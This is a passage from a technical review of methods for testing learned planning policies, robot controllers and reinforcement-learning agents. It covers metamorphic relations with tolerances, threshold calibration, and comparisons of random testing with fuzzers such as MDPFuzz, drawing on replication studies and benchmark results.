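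The paper compares two ways of using this result. The simpler one changes a single feature of each test state and runs the policy on up to ten altered versions. The other keeps a table of the best known upper bound for every state tested so far, and uses each new run to improve the bounds of the others without altering any states. A better bound can expose a bug in a state that passed earlier. It can also expose bugs in the states that led there, because reducing the upper bound for a later state can reduce it for the earlier states in the same run.

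Upper bounds from other sources, such as a short search or Aras, can go into the same table. The next table shows the percentage of test states that each method confirmed as bugs, for six of the nine problem families. The last column shows the results of A\*, a search algorithm that finds optimal plans if it has enough time. It had 30 minutes per state.

| Problem family | Altered states | Shared bounds | Shared bounds and short search | Shared bounds, short search and plan improvement | A\* |
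|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Floortile | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Gripper | 11.0 | 32.9 | 84.0 | 84.1 | 83.8 |
| Matching Blocksworld | 0.7 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Satellite | 42.7 | 52.7 | 53.1 | 58.1 | 53.0 |
| Storage | 10.8 | 3.8 | 25.5 | 32.6 | 32.6 |
| Transport | 25.0 | 27.5 | 29.3 | 35.4 | 34.4 |

The methods in the two left columns are purely metamorphic, since all their bounds come from the policy's own runs. They did nearly as well as A\* in Satellite but missed most of the bugs in Storage. A policy that is wasteful everywhere never produces a good run to compare with, but a search can find a better plan. The shared-bounds method was generally faster than the search-based oracles, except for one with a very small search limit. In three families, the search-based oracle that eventually found more bugs took over 30 minutes to catch up.

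### Choosing test states and locating faults

A tester can also look for states where the policy is more likely to do badly. Eisenhut, Schuler and colleagues (2024), in *New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing*, steered random walks toward states from which the policy's run almost looped back on itself, took a detour between two points, or failed to get steadily closer to the goal. Estimated distances were enough for this, because the oracle still has to prove each bug, so a wrong estimate only wastes a test.

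For the ASNets policies, steering toward detours raised the share of test states confirmed as bugs in Beluga, a simplified logistics problem from Airbus, from 35.9% with unsteered walks to 51.8%. In Woodworking, steering toward runs without steady progress raised it from 55.6% to 88.5%, though an older method that preferred high-cost runs had already reached 78.2%. In Floortile, all the steered walks did worse than unsteered ones. Eisenhut and colleagues doubt that better steering would add much more, since even exact distances gave little further improvement overall.

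In Gripper they found no bugs, although the 2023 experiments had confirmed bugs in 84.1% of test states there. They used a new implementation of ASNets and suggest that the Gripper policy is now optimal. A high detection rate for one trained network therefore may not carry over to another, even if the network type and the problems are the same.

Knowing that a state is a bug doesn't tell developers which action to fix. In *Is This a Good Decision?*, Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues (2025) propose checking the actions along the run one by one. An action is optimal if its cost plus the lowest possible cost from the next state equals the lowest possible cost from the current state. For example, if a known solution from the current state costs 20, and a lower bound shows that any solution starting with the policy's action must cost at least 22, that action was a mistake. In general, though, checking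 one action is as hard as finding an optimal plan, so they suggest checking actions on smaller problems.

Locating a safety fault can be easier. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, define a fault as an action that takes the agent from a state where it could certainly have stayed safe to one where it might not be able to. If a car accelerates toward a wall and crashes, the fault is the acceleration rather than the earlier turn that led there, because the car could still have stayed safe after the turn. They worked backward along unsafe runs and found a fault in 86% of them, almost always just one. Their policies were small networks trained for tasks such as driving a truck along a line without passing either end.

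### What the proofs require

A relaxation oracle is reliable only if its relaxations never make the task harder. Removing a box from a house usually makes a robot's task easier, but not if the box was holding a door open. Simulation relations avoid this risk because a program derives them from the rules of the problem. However, they need a formal description of what every action does, whereas Eniser and colleagues needed only a simulator. Simulators that produce camera images do not normally come with such a description.

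The tester must be able to reset that simulator to a chosen state, including states the policy would never reach on its own, and to fix the random seed. If the policy has a memory, the tester must set that too, because the same room with a different memory is a different starting point. Resets on a physical robot are only approximate, because nobody can put the furniture, battery and wheels back exactly as they were.

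The tester also has to know how much every action adds to the total being measured, and count it the same way in both runs. Adding two legs together works for steps or energy, but not for measures such as average speed. The measure may also differ from the one the policy learned to minimize. If training rewarded a robot for keeping away from furniture, a shorter run past the table proves that the robot wasted steps, but not that it failed at what it was trained to do.

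Wu and colleagues apply similar reasoning to household navigation with four relations that alter a position, an action, a condition or the scene. When sensors and motors add noise, a robot rarely performs exactly the same on two runs of the same task, so relations for physical robots usually need a tolerance.

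## Metamorphic relations with a tolerance, for robots and neural controllers

A relaxation oracle works when the tester knows which of two tasks is easier and the cost of each run. In many tests of neural controllers, the networks that turn camera images or other sensor readings into steering angles or motor commands, the tester knows neither. The tester instead makes a change that should hardly matter, such as dimming the lights in the flat, and expects the robot to do roughly what it did before. For a program to check this, someone has to set a numerical limit on how much the robot's behaviour may change.

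Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, treat any violation of a metamorphic relation as a sign of a fault. That inference is seldom safe when the relation has a tolerance. If a robot's arm swings 15 cm wider on its way to a mug after the lights dim, the new path may be just as good as the old one.

*DeepTest* (2017) used an early rule of this kind on three networks that predict a steering angle from road images. Blurring an image or adding rain should leave the angle about the same. Demanding exactly the same angle would cause many false alarms, because a car can safely tolerate small differences, while a very loose rule would miss real errors. DeepTest therefore accepts the angle θ_t for an altered image if

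(θ̂ − θ_t)² ≤ λ × MSE,

where θ̂ is the human label for the original image, MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images, and λ sets the tolerance.

For simple changes such as blurring, raising the tolerance λ from 1 to 5 cut the number of reported errors from 23,391 to 330, and raising it to 10 left only 3, so most of these errors were small deviations. For fog, raising λ from 1 to 10 cut the number only from 9,018 to 2,801, because many of the deviations were too large to fall within the tolerance even at λ = 10. At λ = 5, a manual review found 130 false alarms among 6,339 reports.

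The tester also has to decide how large a change "should hardly matter". In *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software*, Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2026) test the vision system of a robot that unscrews old laptops by tinting a small patch of the image. They limit the patch to a radius of 80 pixels and the color shift to 48 on a scale of 0 to 255, partly on the advice of their industrial partners. Their relations can then detect cases where the system still recognizes a screw but places it noticeably off its true position.

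### MDPMORPH: thresholds trained on the original agent

Thresholds can also come from the system under test. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *MDPMORPH*, do this for policies trained on Cart Pole, LunarLander and BipedalWalker. They assume that the environment is smooth, so that nearby states lead to nearby next states when the policy takes the same action. In symbols,

‖P(s, a) − P(s′, a)‖ ≤ L ‖s − s′‖,

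where P gives the next state, a is the action and L is a constant. Rewards must be smooth in the same way. The policy must have no memory and must always choose the same action in the same state, which rules out household planners like SPOC. The only randomness allowed is noise in how the environment moves from one state to the next.

MDPMORPH has nine relations, some of which differ only in how they alter the start state. Three of them show the range, with τ standing for a threshold that each relation sets separately:

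- If the start changes slightly, the policy's first action should change by less than τ. Where the policy chooses from a fixed list of actions, it should choose the same one.
- If the start changes slightly, the last few states of the run should stay within τ of the original ones.
- If the policy runs twice from the same start, the two sequences of rewards should stay within τ of each other despite the noise.

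Smoothness doesn't guarantee that these differences are small. If L is 1.1, a gap between two states can grow by 10% at every step and be more than 100 times larger after 50 steps. A policy that chooses from a fixed list of actions also has to switch between them somewhere. In Cart Pole, a good policy might push left when the pole leans slightly left and right when it leans slightly right, so two almost identical starts can call for opposite actions. Li and colleagues offer proofs that their relations hold under the assumptions, but the practical value of each relation still depends on τ.

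The search for the threshold τ starts at zero and runs 4,000 test cases on the original agent. Each violation raises the threshold, and each pass lowers it slightly. Tests on 80 mutants per environment, with altered weights, neurons or layers, check that the threshold still catches faults. A violation by the original agent counts as a false positive, and a faulty mutant that passes counts as a false negative. The training aims first to eliminate false positives, then to minimize false negatives.

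Li and colleagues then tried the relations on 80 other mutants per environment. On average, a relation detected 84% of the mutants, and every mutant violated at least one relation. The original agents violated none. The table shows these results alongside the share of test pairs that violated a relation and the share of tasks that the agents completed.

| Environment | Mutants detected | Test pairs in violation | Tasks completed, original | Tasks completed, average mutant | Mutants at least as successful as the original |
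|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cart Pole | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 4 of 80 |
| LunarLander | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0 of 80 |
| BipedalWalker | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 5 of 80 |

In the 0.84 figure, a mutant counts as detected after a single violation, and each relation had 100 test pairs per suite. A mutant that violated a relation in only 5% of pairs would therefore be detected more than 99% of the time, if the pairs were independent. The share of test pairs that violated a relation, about a third, is the better figure to compare with rates from other studies.

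Most of the mutants were also badly broken. In Cart Pole and BipedalWalker, the median mutant never completed its task, so counting completed tasks would have detected it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about subtler faults, such as a walker that still arrives but takes unnecessary steps. The relations still differed in how many mutants they detected. Comparing rewards from the same start detected at least 95% of mutants in every environment, while comparing final states after a slight change detected all of them in LunarLander but only 54% to 63% in Cart Pole.

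A larger limitation is that the training treats the original agent as correct. If the original mug-finding robot veers toward the sofa whenever its start shifts by a centimeter, training will raise the threshold until this behavior passes. The original agents in the experiment failed 4% to 10% of their tasks but never violated a relation. Li and colleagues therefore restrict trained thresholds to regression testing, in which developers check whether a new version of a system can still do what the old version could. A tester who knows the environment well can set the thresholds by hand instead.

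Developers can also compare two versions of a system without assuming that either is correct. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for simulated driving scenes in which one version of a driving system violates a relation much more severely than the other. A large difference shows that an update changed the behavior, for better or worse. The comparison would not reveal a fault that both versions share to the same degree.

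### Robot arms that follow instructions

Without a trusted earlier version, the tester needs another source for the threshold. Valle and colleagues faced this problem in February 2026 with vision-language-action models, networks that turn a written instruction and camera images into a robot's motor commands. They tested five models (OpenVLA, π0, SpatialVLA, GR00T-N1.5 and EO-1) on two simulated robots and four tasks: picking up an object, moving it near another, putting it on another and putting it in a container.

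Three of the five relations require the robot's path to stay about the same when the tester replaces a verb in the instruction with a synonym, adds an irrelevant object 10 cm from the target, or changes the lighting slightly. The other two require the path to change. If the instruction becomes "don't pick", the robot should stay still or move very differently, and if the target moves, the path should shift in proportion.

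Valle and colleagues applied all five relations to each of 1,864 source runs that had passed a final-state check, giving 9,320 pairs of runs. Of the source runs, 728 came from EO-1 and only 116 from OpenVLA, so the combined results reflect some models much more than others.

They used the Fréchet distance to compare two paths. Imagine a person walking along one path and a dog along the other. Either may slow down or stop, but neither may turn back. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both reach the end. It depends on the widest gap, so one brief swing of the arm can decide the result. Timing has no effect: if the robot follows the same path but pauses for 100 steps halfway, the distance is still zero, so it can miss waste that a step count would reveal.

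### How the threshold fixed the violation rate

Valle and colleagues looked at a preliminary set of distances and chose thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 meters, near the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles. About 80%, 50% and 20% of the distances would therefore exceed the respective thresholds. For the relations that require a similar path, exceeding the threshold is a violation, so the choice of thresholds largely determined the violation rate in advance.

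The published counts support this. They group the reported pairs by whether the follow-up run violated the relation, failed the final-state check, or both.

| Threshold | Violation only | Violation and failed task | Failed task only | Share of all pairs in violation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 m | 3,527 | 3,655 | 640 | 77% |
| 0.2 m | 1,991 | 2,519 | 1,776 | 48% |
| 0.3 m | 882 | 1,418 | 2,877 | 25% |

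The table has 882 where the paper prints 8,882, because only 882 fits the paper's total of 5,177. The last column is the sum of the two violation counts divided by 9,320. Its values don't match 80%, 50% and 20% exactly, perhaps because two of the relations require the path to change and the percentiles were approximate. But they are close enough that a result like "77% of pairs violated a relation" depends more on the threshold than on the robots.

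The overlap with task failures is more informative, because the number of failed follow-up runs, 4,295, doesn't depend on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.2 meters, the relations were violated in 59% of the runs that failed the task and 40% of those that passed. If violations and task failures were independent, about 2,080 pairs would have shown both. The actual number was 2,519, so the two are associated, but only weakly.

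Valle and colleagues recommend the middle threshold, 0.2 meters, as the best compromise because it agrees reasonably well with the final-state check while still adding many reports. Whether it agrees best depends on the measure. The share of violating pairs that also failed the task was 51% at a threshold of 0.1 meters, 56% at 0.2 and 62% at 0.3. The 0.3-meter threshold has the highest share, but it misses two-thirds of the failures.

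### What the robot relations exposed

Testers use these relations to find faults that the final-state check misses, so agreement with that check can't be the only goal. Two experts watched videos of 192 reported cases, half from each method, and described what had gone wrong. The final-state check mostly exposed unfinished tasks and actions in the wrong order. The relations more often exposed movement problems, such as oscillation, abrupt corrections, collisions and needless detours around irrelevant objects.

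Some of these violations are hard to excuse. When the instruction changed from picking up a blue bottle to "Cease the act of picking blue plastic bottle", one robot passed the final-state check but still moved much as before. Other violations are less clearly faults. In one example, changing "Pick" to "Let's pick up" altered the path by more than the tolerance, but the robot completed the task both times. It's odd that such a small change in wording affected the movement, but the new path may have been no worse.

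At the loosest threshold, the relation that adds an irrelevant object produced the most violations in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. A different path may be sensible in this case, since the arm might swing wider to avoid knocking over a can 10 cm from the target. The experts' task was to explain each reported failure, so their descriptions don't show what share were false alarms. Valle and colleagues call violations potential faults.

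Part of the distance may also be ordinary variation between runs. A tester can measure this variation by giving the robot the same scene and instruction twice, much as MDPMORPH compares runs from the same start. If the threshold is below that level, the test would report violations even when the scene and instruction had not changed.

### MetaSpace: tolerances taken from people

The oddly wide path and the ignored instruction both came from robots that had passed the final-state check. Xu and colleagues built MetaSpace to look for misunderstandings that this check can miss. It tests agents in which a multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, controls a household robot, a robotic arm or a drone.

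MetaSpace gives the model questions about images from 158 recorded runs, such as which way it moved between two images, how far apart two objects are, or where the window is from the point of view of someone facing the door. A program turns the answers into logical facts and checks them against six relations.

Four of the relations are exact. Directions must combine correctly, so if the table is east of the door and the lamp is north of the table, the lamp must be northeast of the door. Reversing a question must reverse the direction in the answer and keep the distance the same. The model must not accept two contradictory answers, and its distances must satisfy the triangle inequality.

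The other two need a tolerance because they depend on estimates in meters or on estimated sizes. An object that looks half as tall in a second image should be twice as far away. Let S be an object's apparent size and D its estimated distance in images 1 and 2. The depth relation requires

|S₁/S₂ − D₂/D₁| < ε,

where ε allows a relative error of 10%. If a mug is 100 pixels tall in one image and 50 in the other, and the model puts it at 1 meter and then at 2.3 meters, the distance ratio is 15% too high and the model has violated the relation. The size relation compares two objects instead. If the model estimates that a chair is twice as tall as a bin in one image, it should give nearly the same ratio in another, within 5%.

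Xu and colleagues based these tolerances on five adults who did the same tasks, setting the limits so that about 90% of the adults' estimates would pass. They then varied both tolerances by up to 50% in each direction. The robot-arm thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3 meters also happen to be 50% below and above the middle threshold of 0.2 meters, which makes the two studies useful to compare. The table gives the percentage of test cases in violation, calculated for MetaSpace from the published scores.

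| Tolerance | Robot arm paths | Depth, GPT-4o | Depth, people | Size ratio, GPT-4o | Size ratio, people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% stricter | 77 | 61 | 12 | 25 | 14 |
| Middle setting | 48 | 56 | 7 | 21 | 9 |
| 50% looser | 25 | 52 | 3 | 16 | 6 |

The depth result barely depends on the tolerance, because most of GPT-4o's violations were far larger than the limit. The size result is less secure, because GPT-4o did about as badly with the loosest tolerance as people did with the strictest. The robot arm study has no human results for comparison, so it is harder to say which of its three percentages is right.

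### How agents did on MetaSpace

Xu and colleagues gave 30,300 test cases to each of six agents, controlled by models such as GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The agents violated a relation in about 90,400 cases, almost half the total. On a scale where 1 means no violations, their average scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.52, with GPT-5 the highest. The five people scored 0.96 on a tenth of the cases. They had helped set the limits for the two relations with a tolerance, so their scores on those two partly reflect the calibration, but their scores on the exact relations don't. The models are no longer the latest, so the scores don't show how well current agents would do.

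The agents did much worse on questions about direction, where all six scored below 0.38, than on questions about size, where all but one scored above 0.7. They did worst when describing a scene from another viewpoint. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its score on this task only from 0.11 to 0.15, but asking it to draw a small grid map of the objects first raised the score to 0.45.

Exact relations can be wrong too. MetaSpace counts a step northeast followed by a step north as northeast overall. But if a chair is 1 meter northeast of the door and a lamp is 10 meters north of the chair, the lamp is almost due north of the door, so "north" would be the better answer. Such cases seem to have caused little trouble in practice. Xu and colleagues checked 1,000 randomly chosen violations by hand and found nine false alarms, all from the two relations with a tolerance. In extreme cases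 even people misjudged depth by more than 10%.

They also compared MetaSpace with five existing benchmarks on a separate set of runs. Five reviewers decided which reported errors mattered for the agent's task, and accepted 1,080. MetaSpace had found 988 of these, and EmbodiedBench, which relies mainly on task success, had found 35. However, the reviewers also accepted errors that had done no harm in that run but might in a similar one, and a task-success check cannot detect those.

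Consistent answers can still be wrong. An agent that always confuses left and right can satisfy the symmetry relation, and MetaSpace missed 92 of the 1,080 errors for similar reasons. MetaSpace also tests the model's answers to questions, not the actions it chooses. If the model places the mug to the left of the sink in one answer and to the right in another, at least one answer is wrong, but the robot may still have taken the shortest route to the mug. A policy that outputs only motor commands has no answers to check, so the tester has to compare runs instead.

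## Random testing with random starting states

In random testing, the tester draws starting states at random, runs the unchanged policy from them and applies an oracle, often a simple check for a crash or an unfinished task. Unlike tests that compare two runs, random testing doesn't require anyone to decide which tasks to pair or how their results should relate.

Testing from random starting states requires choosing how likely each state is. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) distinguishes a uniform distribution from an operational profile, which follows how people use the system. For the mug-finding robot, a uniform draw puts the mug in the bathtub as often as on any equally large patch of the kitchen table, while an operational profile puts it in the kitchen most of the time.

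### How many runs it takes

Let p be the probability that a randomly drawn run is faulty and the oracle reports it. If the runs are independent, all n of them miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one detection is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.01 and n = 300, the chance of detecting the fault at least once is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The first detection takes 1/p runs on average, or 100 in this case, but there is a 37% chance that the first 100 runs all miss the fault. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of detection takes about 3/p runs, so a fault that appears once in 1,000 runs needs about 3,000.

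The formula is also useful when every run passes. If 300 random runs reveal no fault, p is probably below 1%, because a policy with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 300. The taxonomic review lists support for statistical estimates among the main advantages of random testing. A search that deliberately picks difficult starts does not directly provide such an estimate.

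The value of p depends on the oracle as well as the policy. If a crash check misses half of the faulty runs, p falls from 0.01 to 0.005, and 300 runs have only a 78% chance of detecting a fault. An oracle that checks for wasted steps can make p much larger. In the Gripper problems, one such oracle confirmed bugs in about 90% of the test states that the policy solved, so testing two states like those would give a 99% chance of detecting a bug.

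### When guidance helps

Guided testing methods choose starting states to try to raise p. Many are fuzzers, programs that generate large numbers of test inputs, often by making small random changes to earlier ones.

Guidance helps most when faults are rare and clustered. Suppose the robot crashes in one flat in 1,000, always because a glass table stands near the door. Random testing needs 1,000 runs on average for each crash. Once a fuzzer finds a crash, it can keep the table where it is and move the other furniture, and perhaps half of the new runs will crash. Finding the first crash is harder, because the fuzzer needs some signal from passing runs, such as a score that drops as the table gets closer to the door.

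The improvement also has to cover its cost. If a random run takes time t and a guided run takes time u, including the time spent choosing it, guidance finds more faults per hour only if

q/u > p/t,

where q is the detection probability of a guided run. A method that doubles the time per run must therefore more than double the detection probability. *Program State Abstraction for Feedback-Driven Fuzz Testing using Likely Invariants* (2020) describes the same trade-off for ordinary software: making a systematic technique more effective also makes it more expensive, and for programs above a certain size random testing becomes more efficient.

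Guided search has little room to improve on random testing when faults are common. In *Search-Based Test Generation for Robotic Motion Planning Algorithms*, Baughan, Hatch and colleagues (2021) planted five bugs in a hand-written path planner and compared random scenes with an evolutionary search for difficult ones. Both methods caught every bug in all five trials, and random testing was somewhat faster overall. The evolutionary search mostly moved the start and goal further apart, and it needed many similar scenes to find a search direction. Random scenes were more varied from the beginning, and a few dozen were almost certain to expose any of the bugs.

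### How MDPFuzz chooses its tests

Learned policies usually fail less often than programs with planted bugs. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) introduced a fuzzer for these policies that became a standard point of comparison. The fuzzer keeps a pool of starting states and gives each one a sensitivity score and a coverage score.

Sensitivity measures how much a small change to the start affects the total reward, the score the environment gives the policy during a run. If the robot earns 80 from one start and 50 after the mug moves by a centimeter, the sensitivity is 30. MDPFuzz picks starts from the pool with probability proportional to their sensitivity, because changes to a sensitive start are more likely to alter the outcome.

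Coverage measures how familiar a run looks. For a run through states s₀, s₁ and so on, MDPFuzz calculates

d = p(s₀) × ∏ p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ),

where each p is an estimated probability density. It gets these estimates from two Gaussian mixture models, which describe the states seen so far as a set of overlapping bell curves. One handles single states and the other handles pairs of consecutive states. A low value of d means that the policy has gone through an unusual sequence.

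MDPFuzz then changes the chosen start slightly and runs the policy. If the run fails, the fuzzer records the new start as a failure. If it passes, the fuzzer adds the new start to the pool only if the run earned less reward than the original run or had low coverage. Pang and colleagues compared this method with a version that ignored coverage, in 12-hour tests on four tasks, and reported that using coverage found more failures. They did not compare either version with random testing.

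### Replicating MDPFuzz

*Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni and Gotlieb, 2024) reports serious bugs in the original MDPFuzz code. In Coop Navi, where several agents must spread out over a set of landmarks without colliding, the program stored references to the starting states instead of copies. As each run changed its state, the pool filled with final states, and tests that began from them were very short. The code also calculated slightly altered starts for the sensitivity score but never ran the policy from them. In Bipedal Walker, the check that a changed start differed from the original was disabled, so about 20% of the changes did nothing.

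The comparison without coverage had problems too. The code included that version only for Bipedal Walker, where it still calculated coverage but ignored the result. Pang and colleagues suggested creating the missing versions in the same way, by changing only the condition for adding starts to the pool. If they had done this in their own experiments, the simpler fuzzer would have spent time calculating coverage it didn't use.

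Mazouni and Gotlieb repaired the code and repeated the original experiments. The version without coverage now found more faults in three of the four tasks. In those three, it ran as many tests in less than six hours as the full version ran in 12. Coverage helped only in CARLA, a driving simulator. When they left the Coop Navi bugs in place, they got results like the original ones, which suggests the bugs were present during the original evaluation.

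They then wrote both fuzzers again from the published description and added random testing. They used seven tasks:

- ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft
- Bipedal Walker, CARLA and Coop Navi
- Cart Pole and Lunar Lander
- Taxi, where a policy picks up and delivers a passenger on a grid

Each method ran 5,000 tests per task, repeated with five random seeds (three for CARLA). Both fuzzers found more faults than random testing in six of the seven tasks, and all three methods did about equally well in Lunar Lander. The version without coverage always found at least as many faults as full MDPFuzz, with 175% more in ACAS Xu and 33% more in CARLA.

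This experiment fixed the number of tests, so the slowness of the coverage calculation cannot explain the result. Coverage did not lead to better tests, and it more than doubled the total running time in every task except CARLA, where the simulation itself is slow. Mazouni and Gotlieb tried other settings for the coverage model, including 20 combinations of its two main parameters, and found none that justified using it. Their results still support guidance by sensitivity and reward, since the simpler fuzzer usually beat random testing.

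Lunar Lander is a puzzling exception. The policy failed from only about 0.5% of starts, and a check of four million evenly spaced starts showed that the failures were clustered. A fuzzer should do well when failures are rare and clustered. Later work on the same game suggests a reason.

### The cost of finding the first failure

In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) measured how many tests each testing method needed to find its first failure. They chose well-trained agents that failed in fewer than 500 of 100,000 random tests. Their method, Prior Random Testing, spreads starting states evenly but begins with those that people expect to be hardest, such as a fast-moving cart in Cart Pole. It doesn't use the results of earlier runs.

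They compared it with random testing and four other methods. CureFuzz is a fuzzer that favors unfamiliar runs. Quality diversity collects varied behaviors and concentrates on starts with low rewards. G-Model trains a generative model to produce new starts. The table shows the average number of tests over 20 repetitions. Its last row gives 1/p, calculated from the number of failures in the 100,000 random tests.

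| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| Quality diversity | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |
| 1/p | 442 | 610 | 1,786 | 893 |

Random testing's results were close enough to 1/p that chance could explain the differences. It did better than all four existing guided methods in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but worse than three of them in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley.

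Lin and colleagues explain this by mapping the rewards. In Cart Pole, every passing run earns 500, so a fuzzer can't use rewards to decide where to search. In Lunar Lander, many passing runs from the middle of the input range earn low rewards, which can draw a search away from the failures near the edge. This could also explain why the fuzzers did no better than random testing in the replication, although the two studies tested different agents. In Mountain Car, low-reward passing runs surround the failures and lead the search toward them.

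The table's count of 96 tests for MDPFuzz in Mountain Car excludes the 2,000 passing runs that both MDPFuzz and CureFuzz began with. Including them would raise the MDPFuzz total to about 2,100, nearly the same as random testing. At a rate of 56 failures in 100,000 tests, a tester who drew 2,000 random starts would have had about a 67% chance of finding a failure before the fuzzer began. Preparing the passing runs is more worthwhile for a tester who wants many failures, because the fuzzer can keep using the same pool.

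That difference in goals helps reconcile this study with the replication, in which fuzzers beat random testing in Cart Pole. Mazouni and Gotlieb counted all the faults in 5,000 tests, so a fuzzer that was slow to find its first failure could still reach a high count by finding many similar failures near it.

In three of the four games, human knowledge was a better guide to the first failure than rewards were. Prior Random Testing, which uses that knowledge, needed 58% to 87% fewer tests than random testing across all four. Its advantage depends on guessing well which starting states are hard. In Mountain Car, Lin and colleagues expected most failures when the car started at rest near the bottom of the valley, but the failures were somewhat further right. The method still needed only a fifth as many tests as random testing, but far more than it needed in Cart Pole or Lunar Lander.

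### Twelve hours of testing

Comparing methods on a fixed number of tests ignores the time they spend choosing those tests. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) instead gave random testing and five guided methods 12 hours each. They used an updated version of MDPFuzz because of the replication. They also added SeqDivFuzz, which stops a run early if it is too similar to previous ones. To exclude impossible tasks, they counted a crash only if a separate, more reliable policy succeeded from the same starting state.

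The table gives averages over five repetitions.

| Method | Mountain Car, tests | Mountain Car, crashes | Bipedal Walker, tests | Bipedal Walker, crashes | CARLA, tests | CARLA, crashes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random testing | 626,885 | 5,731 | 444,764 | 8,026 | 2,377 | 157 |
| MDPFuzz | 446,376 | 5,861 | 359,301 | 11,945 | 1,909 | 291 |
| Quality diversity | 453,012 | 5,455 | 131,919 | 7,330 | 2,175 | 195 |
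| G-Model | 247,001 | 1,210 | 100,906 | 1,050 | 2,380 | 188 |
| CureFuzz | 86,480 | 1,045 | 87,379 | 1,000 | 2,217 | 140 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 86,868 | 1,048 | 7,413 | 97 | 2,067 | 77 |

Random testing came second in the two simpler tasks. In Mountain Car, an MDPFuzz test was 44% more likely to reveal a crash than a random one, but MDPFuzz ran 29% fewer tests, so it found only 2% more crashes. CureFuzz tests also revealed crashes more often than random ones (1.21% against 0.91%), but CureFuzz ran far fewer tests, partly because it, like SeqDivFuzz, discards starting states aggressively and ran out of them within four hours.

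In CARLA, random testing fell to fourth place. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the much larger range of possible scenes. Another possible reason is that random testing lost its speed advantage, because driving simulations are so slow that every method ran about 2,000 tests. But the results of the two leading methods varied widely between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 55% of the average for MDPFuzz and 68% for quality diversity. A single 12-hour search with either could easily do worse than random testing.

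A testing method can find more crashes without finding more kinds of crash. Kang and colleagues grouped crashes by how the agent behaved. In CARLA, the crashes from random testing fell into an average of 6.2 groups, while those from MDPFuzz fell into only two. Mazouni and Gotlieb saw a similar pattern in CARLA and Coop Navi, where random testing found widely scattered faults and the fuzzers found faults concentrated in particular clusters. A developer who wants to know the different ways a policy can fail may therefore learn more from random testing, even if it finds fewer crashes.

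### When only 50 runs are affordable

Random testing does worst when each run takes a lot of time or compute and the tester already has useful data. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang et al., 2026) allowed each method only 50 simulator runs. Its own method uses the log of an agent's training to build a model that predicts the agent's actions and how the environment responds. The model can estimate whether a run from a new start would fail without using the simulator. In the simplest version, it scores 3,000 random starts in about 30 seconds, and the tester simulates the 50 most likely to fail.

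In a parking task, random testing found an average of 0.5 new failures, while the best search using DreamTest found 14.5. The parking agent failed in about 1.4% of the logged scenes when Xu and colleagues reran them, so 50 random runs had about an even chance of finding any failure. In Humanoid, where a simulated robot must stay upright, DreamTest found 21.5 failures, while random testing and two versions of MDPFuzz found at most four.

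DreamTest also found 12.2 failures in DonkeyCar, where an agent steers around a track using camera images, while random testing found fewer than one. Yet the agent had failed on 12.8% of the logged roads that Xu and colleagues reran, and at that rate fifty roads should have produced about six failures. Perhaps the random generator produces easier roads than those in the log. If so, p differs greatly between the two sources, even though the policy and the oracle are the same.

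These results count simulator runs, not total time. Training one DreamTest model took from 20 minutes to an hour, and the best results used ten models. Training them makes sense for slow simulators or physical robots, but less so for Mountain Car, where random testing can run over 600,000 tests in 12 hours.

Guided searches can also waste runs on failures the tester already knows about. In DonkeyCar, one version of DreamTest started from failures in the training log and found an average of 36.8 failures in 50 runs, but 33 of them were exact copies of logged ones. Xu and colleagues excluded such copies from their main results.

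### Failures that no policy could avoid

A high failure count also means little if the tasks were impossible. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (August 2025) used MDPFuzz to generate failures in four simplified Atari games, then checked whether other well-trained policies could pass the same tests. They confirmed that 89% of the failures were avoidable in Seaquest but only 38% in Space Invaders. The other failures may also have been avoidable, but the researchers suspect that many were not. A test failed if the game ended within ten steps, so the policy may sometimes have had no way to survive.

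Some avoidable failures were also specific to one policy. In Breakout, 20 other policies failed an average of only 24% of the tests that the original policy had failed. When Betten and colleagues used 15 policies instead of one to select the tests, average failure rates rose by about 5 to 17 percentage points across the four games. They did not compare guided testing with random sampling, so their results don't show whether random starts would have produced a smaller share of impossible tests.

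### Random starts and random weights

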